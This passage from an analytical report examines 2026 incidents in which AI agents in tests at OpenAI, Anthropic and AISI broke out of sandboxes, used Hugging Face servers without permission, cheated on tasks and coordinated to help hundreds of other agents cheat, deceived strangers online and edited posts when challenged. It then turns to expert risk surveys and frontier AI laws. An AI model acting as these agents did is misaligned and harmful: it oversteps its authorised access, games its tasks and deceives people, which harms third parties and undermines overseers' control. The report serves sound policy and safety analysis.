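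All the GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with such actions used Mythos 5, and they make up about a fifth of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model. This rate is less striking than it sounds because the runs were not independent of one another. One agent left public instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions were part of this connected activity.

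AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had not specifically instructed them not to deceive people. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

The three sets of tests differed in ways that matter for interpreting them:

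| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Relevant instructions | Use only the specified flaw | This is a simulation without internet access | None against deceiving people online |
| Cooperation between agents | Hundreds at once | None | Some reuse of earlier agents' work |
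| How the incident came to light | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Security staff saw unusual traffic |

### Warning shot or normal accident?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. Yoshua Bengio gave governments a similar warning in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, saying that agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, was more careful. It thinks the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic security. Its more serious concern is that the way companies now train agents may give them goals of their own and a tendency to hide what they do.

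The incident is a warning only if its causes are likely to recur in more capable systems, and there is some evidence that they are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent because persistence is useful, kept going. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. Its rarity is harder to accept after the British tests, in which hard tasks and persistent agents again led to trouble, although with far less coordination.

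Anthropic's newer models, however, did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, and the company found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next. Developers can apparently reduce this behaviour when they look for it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem because none combined an impossible task with mixed signals about what was real.

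The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a calmer view. It compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, or 10% of the network. The damage was unintended, and the shock led to the first national computer emergency team. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will sometimes fail even if their managers do everything right. The foundation recommends building networks that can respond to rogue agents, and warns against simply banning risky experiments.

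The comparison is useful for policy because both the worm and the agents exposed weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could have exploited. The foundation also admits that the institutions created after the worm took nearly two decades to mature, and that there is less time now.

But the term "normal accident" only partly fits the facts. OpenAI's management made mistakes. Its staff saw warning signs in May and June, and it restarted the tests two days after finding a compromised server. Acting on the first alert might well have prevented the attack, which makes it an avoidable accident. Unlike the worm, which followed a fixed program, the agents also looked for new routes when old ones failed. And Perrow himself concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, so his theory gives little reason to be relaxed about accidents.

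### A failure of containment

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". On this reading, people left security gaps and should learn to close them. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of the Hugging Face case.

Ordinary users plausibly face much less risk than the tests suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology found that all the incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was watching in real time, and there was some route to the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in its customers' products could reduce the tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. It also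 ran some of the recorded actions past an automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's results are preliminary, and the company has an interest in reassuring its customers.

Gaps in containment let the agents reach real systems, but they don't explain why the agents attacked them. Every agent in the British tests had internet access, yet agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of 122 runs. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued despite stronger hints that its targets were real. These differences between models suggest that internet access was not the only cause of the attacks.

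In an earlier, small-scale case at OpenAI, a model had explicit instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, it spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox to post a public proposal on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Relying on filters also has a practical limit, because testers must switch them off to measure what a model can do at its worst. The most capable systems will therefore still sometimes run under the conditions that produced these incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all announced tighter network controls and closer monitoring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, accepts that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up.

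### Was it publicity?

People who think the industry's warnings serve as advertising could say the same of these disclosures. OpenAI's description of its research model as "highly capable" could help its reputation among investors.

The order of events is evidence against the claim that OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion for publicity. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and announced the intrusion before anyone at OpenAI connected it with the company's agents. OpenAI then had little choice about disclosing its part. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions about the incident, which would be strange if the company wanted publicity. The disclosure has since led to official inquiries and a lawsuit against OpenAI. AISI sells nothing, and its report embarrasses AISI itself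 as well as two companies.

There is more reason to doubt the details. OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could publish, and most of the findings about Claude come from Anthropic itself. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI plans a similar review. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the British government made no one from AISI available to comment.

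### Intention and agency

Another response is that the agents had no intentions, so it is a mistake to say they went beyond their instructions. They produced text, and computers ran the parts that were commands.

Whether a language model can intend something is partly a dispute about the word "intend". A system that keeps looking for routes to a result, and changes its method when one fails, is dangerous in much the same way whether or not it intends the result. The objection is still a good reason not to take the agents' words at face value. Anthropic's retraction shows how misleading a model's account of itself can be, even when the model writes it at the time rather than afterwards as in the PocketOS case. The agents' actions, and how they changed when researchers altered the agents' situation, are better evidence.

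Independent agency is a stricter test, because it requires an agent to act on aims that no user, operator or developer set. The agents mostly do not meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that they were trying to complete their tasks, or appear to complete them, and were not pursuing "any broader goal". Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. AISI likewise attributes the deception it saw to an agent's attempt to solve the exercise.

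On this view, it is hardest to explain why some agents put their own tasks at risk for the group. OpenAI had told each agent to complete one task, and had not told any of them to help hundreds of others cheat. A sceptic can point out that the recruiters looked for agents that had little to lose. In one message, a recruiter told another agent that the experiment would not lower its score and could save hundreds of others. OpenAI traces the habit to training in which agents cooperated through an official tool. That seems plausible, but it means training had given the agents an aim, helping other agents, that OpenAI had not set in this situation. The aim was narrow and served the scores that agents were already pursuing. Nobody has shown that it lasted beyond the test or extended to anything like gaining power.

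This is the most reasonable basis for the UN panel's remark about agents adopting goals of their own. The remark accurately describes goals that arise during a task without anyone assigning them, though it would be too strong if it meant that the agents had plans for themselves.

### How serious were the incidents?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had published a scale for such events five months before the attack. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that would precede a threat and then watch for them. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning levels depend on where the signs appear and how often:

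| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, and there are few ways to limit large-scale harm |

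In August, the institute placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2 because their effects had moved from test environments to real systems and they all involved the same sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. For example, the agents used Hugging Face's servers without permission.

The Level 2 rating is debatable. The institute itself found three signs in the British case (unauthorised acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three signs in a single case is one of the descriptions of Level 4. The agent in that case also edited its posts when challenged, which looks like concealment. But the Level 4 description begins with widespread incidents, and these were few. Level 1 is also arguable, because every incident began in a controlled test and none involved an ordinary customer. The scale is unclear about whether a case must meet every part of a level's description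 or only one, so readers could reasonably assign the same events to Level 1, 2 or 4. The institute also made its judgment on 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports.

Level 2 is a fair compromise, then, but a government should not attach legal consequences to these levels until the definitions are tighter.

### What the evidence does to the three claims

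The incidents have different implications for the claims that AI systems have no will of their own, exist only inside computers, and can do only what they learned in training.

The claim about software is much less reassuring than it was, although it remains literally true because everything the agents did took place on computers. One agent tried to manipulate strangers through their screens, and another agent's package ran on 15 machines whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The British agent failed because a person was alert, and AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

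The weak version of the training claim also holds, and the OpenAI case supports it, because cheating, probing and improvised communication had all appeared in training first. The strong version, in which a system only repeats or recombines what it has learned, looks much less useful. The agents found software flaws that nobody had reported and invented rules for settling conflicts among themselves. This could still be called recombination, but so could most human invention, and the label would be of little help in predicting what a system might do next. In these cases, training did not keep behaviour within limits that developers chose.

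The claim that today's systems have no will holds up best, if it means that nobody has shown a system with lasting aims of its own. The agents used forbidden means to pursue the tasks they were assigned. But the claim is much less reassuring than many people thought, because the agents' lack of a wider aim did not protect Hugging Face.

### Present capability

None of this shows that AI systems could now escape control permanently. The best recent assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers only the automation of AI research, not every route to losing control. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

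The February report names capability, propensity and access as the three conditions for loss of control. The summer's incidents provide real examples of access and of a propensity to break rules, but not of a propensity to resist people who try to regain control. Capability has clearly grown since February. Agents took over servers at two companies and coordinated by the hundreds, but in the known cases they lost what they had taken once people acted. The research model could not prevent OpenAI from shutting it down, and the published accounts show no sign that it tried.

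The finding that present systems lack the capabilities for full loss of control still seems right, but the gap between the capabilities they have and those they would need is smaller and harder to measure than it was. Much of the uncertainty comes from how long people took to notice the incidents. AISI discovered its incident about three days after the behaviour began. OpenAI took 12 days after the first message on the July board to connect its agents with the attack, and by then many of the runs had ended for reasons investigators could not establish. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, and the company found it in August.

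## How experts rate the risks, and what follows for priorities

Both sides of the dispute cite surveys of AI researchers. People who would put present harms first cite one in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. People who would put loss of control first cite another, in which half of researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more. The two results are compatible because the first survey asked what worried researchers most, while the second asked how likely they thought such an outcome was.

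### What worries AI researchers most

The 3% comes from a team at University College London, which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. One question was open: "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK, the team tried sorting the answers automatically but ended up reading and labelling them by hand. The 3,718 labelled answers included these topics:

| Topic | Share of answers |
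|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

No topic dominates, and the ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the topics. Some answers received several labels, so the shares in the full list add up to well over 100%. Existential risk and alignment together account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. If the team had combined them into one topic, its share might have come close to that of jobs.

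The top of the list is also less clearly about present harm than it looks, because "malicious use" could mean a fake shop or an engineered pandemic, and few respondents gave details.

More importantly, researchers can name different greatest worries even when they agree on how likely each risk is. Suppose two researchers both think that AI will certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. One names misinformation because she sees it every day, and the other names extinction because it would be so much worse. The survey would count them on opposite sides. If all 4,000 researchers thought like the first one, existential risk would have scored 0% even though everyone gave it a 5% chance. Similarly, fewer researchers named fraud than existential risk, but it would be wrong to conclude that fraud is less likely.

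The answers are also old. The team collected them in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). At that time, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse.

### Where the 5% comes from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked AI researchers to estimate probabilities. In its 2023 survey, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

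About 20,000 researchers received invitations to the AI Impacts survey, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. If others declined for the same reason, those who took part were probably more worried than the field as a whole. Mentioning extinction in a question also prompts people to think about it, so the survey probably overstates concern among researchers. The London survey probably understates it, because its open question misses people who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else.

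AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. A more recent survey asked about policy, and more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This finding is closer to what a government wants to know, although a researcher could favour a slowdown out of concern for jobs without considering extinction.

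AI experts are not necessarily experts in the dangers of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals would lead a system to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because only worried people bother to learn them, but we can't tell which from the survey.

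### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful survey for setting priorities because experts answered the same questions about each of 24 risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

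For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

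Under business as usual, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, hacking and weapons design. They gave 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% to the centralisation of power and 12.8% to false information. They rated 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and by 8 points to 9% for misalignment, but no risk fell below 5%.

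These numbers are startlingly high for a five-year period, in large part because of how catastrophe was defined. An outcome qualified if it caused more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to such things as privacy or democracy. American regulators typically value a prevented death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths are equivalent to more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected large losses and no deaths could still have given a high figure.

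Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. Ordinary losses can still add up to $100 billion. One expert, who doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage from AI misinformation "below $100B in 5 years", was evidently adding up many scams and bad decisions. Another expert might have imagined a single disaster, so the 12.8% for false information probably mixes the two interpretations.

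The 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" is not the chance of an AI takeover, because that category includes harm from people who deliberately misuse those capabilities. Systems that pursue their own goals come under misalignment, and the experts disagreed sharply about them. Some thought current designs could not have real goals, while others expected the harm to be catastrophic if it came.

The categories overlap, so the figures should not be combined as if the risks were independent. An AI-designed bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon, and a war could bring several of the listed catastrophes at once. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of producing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

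The same panel also provides evidence that experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they expect it to be. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity.

### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probability of precisely defined events and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues report that participants in such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high.

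The tournaments used a far higher threshold, for example 800 million deaths, and did not count financial losses. The Delphi figures are also means, while tournaments usually report medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 80%, the mean is 8.9% but the median is 1%. The choice of average could matter a great deal for catastrophic outcomes, on which the Delphi experts disagreed most.

Tournaments and surveys also differ in who takes part. Tournaments include "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both groups answered the same question, so the definition can't explain that gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried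 about it.

The superforecasters could still be wrong. Their record is on questions that could be checked within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. In the 2022 tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, so both groups were wrong, though the experts were less so. People who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated the danger.

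### The insiders' numbers

In September 2026 the public learned that people at AI companies routinely estimate the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade received the most attention. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

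Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists older estimates by better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Other estimates are even further apart. Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

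These people are not all estimating the same thing. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Some estimates are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that month, expects people to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. He is not predicting that they will build it, but he did say that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

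The time periods also differ and are easy to confuse. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years, but Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) attaches it to 2030, which makes the claim considerably more alarming than it was.

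Her main objection is that a number like 10% makes a claim sound scientific and authoritative when no data support it. This is a good objection, and Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The people making these estimates also work together and read one another, so five colleagues who all say 10% provide much less evidence than five independent measurements would. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory may say 10% simply to mean that they are very uncertain, but outsiders hear it as they would hear a warning from Boeing's head of safety before take-off.

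Still, policymakers would have to guess at the probability even without the numbers. "Meaningful risk" could refer to a chance of 1% or 40%, and a government that does nothing about a danger is in effect treating its probability as low. But the insiders' numbers are poor evidence for any particular figure, so a calculation whose result changes when 10% becomes 2% should not rest on them.

### Ranking the same risks in three ways

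A government that accepted the Delphi figures would still have to decide which figure to rank the risks by. The table ranks six of the 24 risks by the likelihood of catastrophe, by how much pragmatic mitigations would reduce that likelihood, and by the likelihood that would remain. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries.

| Risk | Chance under business as usual | Reduction (percentage points) | Chance that remains |
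|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (1st) | 10 (joint 1st) | 12% (joint 1st) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (2nd) | 9 (3rd) | 12% (joint 1st) |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (3rd) | 7 | 11% (3rd) |
| Misalignment | about 17% (joint 4th) | 8 | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (joint 4th) | 10 (joint 1st) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (6th) | 3 to 8 | 5% to 10% |

(The starting figure for misalignment is the remaining 9% plus the 8-point reduction, and the reduction for power centralisation is 18 minus 11. False information must end between 5% and 10%, because every risk kept at least 5% and it was not among the five that stayed above 10%.)

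Competitive dynamics changes rank the most. It is near the bottom by likelihood, tied for first by how much mitigation reduces the risk, and near the bottom again by the risk that remains. Power centralisation is third by likelihood, but the experts expected mitigation to reduce it less than it would reduce the risks ranked above it. For two risks outside the table, the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe after mitigation were 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. Neither is among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but both rank above misalignment after mitigation.

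Each ranking suits a different decision. An official with money to spend should care most about how much the spending would reduce each risk. A legislator deciding whether to allow an activity at all should look at the danger that would remain after reasonable precautions. Likelihood alone isn't enough for either decision, although it is the figure people usually quote.

The table doesn't include cost because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about it. If slowing a race between countries cost ten times as much as securing models against misuse, a 10-point reduction in the danger from racing would be a poor use of money. They also did not define "pragmatic mitigations", so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a new regulator. Some of the reductions may be large because those risks started high and had more room to fall.

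The differences are small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, so a different panel could easily have ranked the two in the opposite order. The figures can support a judgement that several risks deserve serious attention, but they don't justify spending twice as much on the first-ranked risk as on the third.

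### Comparing fraud with a catastrophe

The Delphi study used one scale for every risk. A government can also compare present harm directly with a possible disaster by multiplying size by probability, the method that AlgorithmWatch objects to. For example, the FBI's total for AI-related complaints in 2025 was $893 million, about 0.9% of the $100 billion that the Delphi study sets as the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss. If losses stayed the same each year, they would equal the expected loss from a 0.9% yearly chance of losing $100 billion. Over five years, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 4.4%.

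The Delphi study's panel put all 24 risks above 4.4%, even with mitigation, so by its estimates any one of them would outweigh this fraud. Someone who put the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1% would conclude the opposite, because the expected loss would be only $100 million a year. The comparison depends almost entirely on a guess about the chance of a disaster, whereas the fraud figure is at least a count of real complaints.

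The comparison leaves out a lot of present harm, because the FBI's figure counts only reported financial losses and so excludes the harm from suicides, wrongful arrests and sexual images. It may also understate the harm from losing control of AI, which it values at $100 billion. If the disaster killed a million people, and each death were valued at $10 million, a yearly chance of only about 1 in 11,000 would make the expected loss equal to the fraud losses.

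Priorities should also depend on how much harm each measure would prevent, rather than on the total harm from each risk. If a rule for banks prevented a tenth of the fraud, it would save about $89 million a year. If better containment lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.9% to 0.8%, the expected saving would be $100 million a year. These amounts are so close that a small error in either assumption would reverse their order. If both measures cost $5 million, a sensible government would adopt both.

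### What the numbers don't settle

The Delphi scale puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as "existential threat to humanity", though a country can recover from such a terrible loss. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and the American economy kept growing. Two risks with the same percentage may therefore differ enormously in whether anyone could recover from them, and a government that cares about recoverability has to consider it separately. Doing so would give more priority to rogue AI, but also to permanent authoritarian rule, which is at the same level of the scale and which people could bring about with AI that obeyed them perfectly.

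Totals also don't show how losses are distributed. The AI-related complaints to the FBI involve an average loss of about $40,000. A $100 billion loss spread evenly over the US population would be about $300 per person. Measured in total dollars, the $100 billion loss is more than a hundred times as bad as the losses in those complaints combined, but many people would rather lose $300 than see a neighbour lose her savings. (Real disasters are not spread evenly either, and poor people usually have the least protection.) How much extra weight to give concentrated losses is a moral question on which AI experts have no special authority.

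Experts do have relevant knowledge about who is exposed and who could prevent the harm. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, and assigned most of the responsibility for action to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study's research team, compares this with aviation, where passengers are most at risk but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. There, binding standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. The team concludes that voluntary action by AI developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage. Like the wider argument about responsibility, this helps more in deciding whom to regulate than in deciding which harm to address first.

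Policymakers still have to decide how to act on probabilities that nobody trusts. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But the guidelines they cite include American rules for dams, whose risks engineers can estimate from records of past failures. Applying the same limit to an average of expert opinion treats that opinion as more precise than it is.

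A more modest approach is to ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a team of inspectors costs $50 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. The team pays for itself if that chance is above 0.5%. An official who can't know whether the true figure is 1% or 5% can still justify the team, because both are above the threshold. If the disaster were a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the threshold would fall to 0.005%. The inspectors' effectiveness is also a guess, but a government could learn something about it from a small trial.

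The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 people for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before that year's incidents, which the lead author expects would have influenced the results. The answers are hard to interpret as forecasts because they combine a belief about the danger with a view of how much danger is acceptable, but a policy decision requires both judgments.

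A low threshold lets in many speculative disasters, so a government also needs some evidence that the mechanism is real. For loss of control, it can now point to agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company. That is stronger evidence than was available when AI Impacts sent out its questions in 2023.

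## What laws and governments have put first

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws in the autumn of 2025. He signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause, on 29 September, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). On 13 October he signed SB 243, which deals with companion chatbots, a type of product that some parents blame for their children's suicides. Legislators elsewhere have also tended to write separate laws for the two problems, so they have seldom had to rank them openly. Their priorities show up in less visible details, such as when the laws take effect and who may sue.

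### Laws about uses and laws about models

Laws on present harms usually apply to a particular use of AI. Under SB 243, a company that offers a companion chatbot must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, companies will report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will not include how often a chatbot answers suicidal users badly, which is what outsiders most need to know.

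The Take It Down Act, a US federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but the victim has to find them first. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems used in areas such as hiring, public benefits and policing. Suppliers will have to check their data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it, duties that closely match the problems in the Dutch benefits scandal.

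Laws on frontier developers instead apply based on the computing power used to train a model. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

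| Law | Harm | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content for minors | Companies offering companion chatbots | Offering one in California | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Intimate images published without consent | Publishers and platforms | Publication, or a victim's request | Prison or fines; removal within 48 hours |
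| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suppliers and users of the system | The system's purpose, such as hiring | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophe | Frontier developers | Computing power used in training | State penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Catastrophe | Frontier developers | Computing power used in training | State penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
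| AI Act, systemic-risk duties (EU) | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Their developers | Computing power, or a decision by the European Commission | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Each trigger leaves a gap. A hiring program that wrongly rejects older applicants may need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that triggers the frontier laws. A law about uses may not reach even a very dangerous research model if it never leaves the laboratory, because it has no customers.

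The laws also differ in who can sue. A family can sue under SB 243, but individuals can't sue under Illinois's frontier law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. IRMI, an insurance publisher, reports the same of New York's law. In both states, enforcement depends on whether the attorney general has the staff and the will to act. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, such as negligence, but they can't rely on the new duties.

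### How the frontier laws define losing control

The three state laws rest on a shared idea of "catastrophic risk". In the version that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* summarises, this is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and "evading the control of its developer or user". (Skadden gives New York's threshold as 100 people, while Latham & Watkins treat the three laws as consistent. New York's legislature first passed the bill with the higher figure and amended the law in March 2026, so Latham &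 Watkins are probably right.)

Loss of control in this sense matters only if it could hurt many people or destroy a great deal of property. The EU's definition is broader because it covers a system that nobody can stop, even if the system has not hurt anyone. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they are meeting their duties, names loss of control as one of four systemic risks and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN's scientific panel adopted a definition with similar wording in 2026.

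The states set a separate and higher bar for reporting. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the "critical safety incidents" that a developer in Illinois must report. They include stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control "that causes death or bodily injury". A fourth category, the only one that doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has the same four categories.

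These definitions are a compromise. SB 53 followed SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch". A narrow trigger spares companies from reporting every odd laboratory result, of which there are many. But a system that requires reports only after an injury collects little information about the accidents that are supposed to give warning.

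### Europe put off the rules on present harm

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In 2026 the European Union changed the schedule through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

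| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
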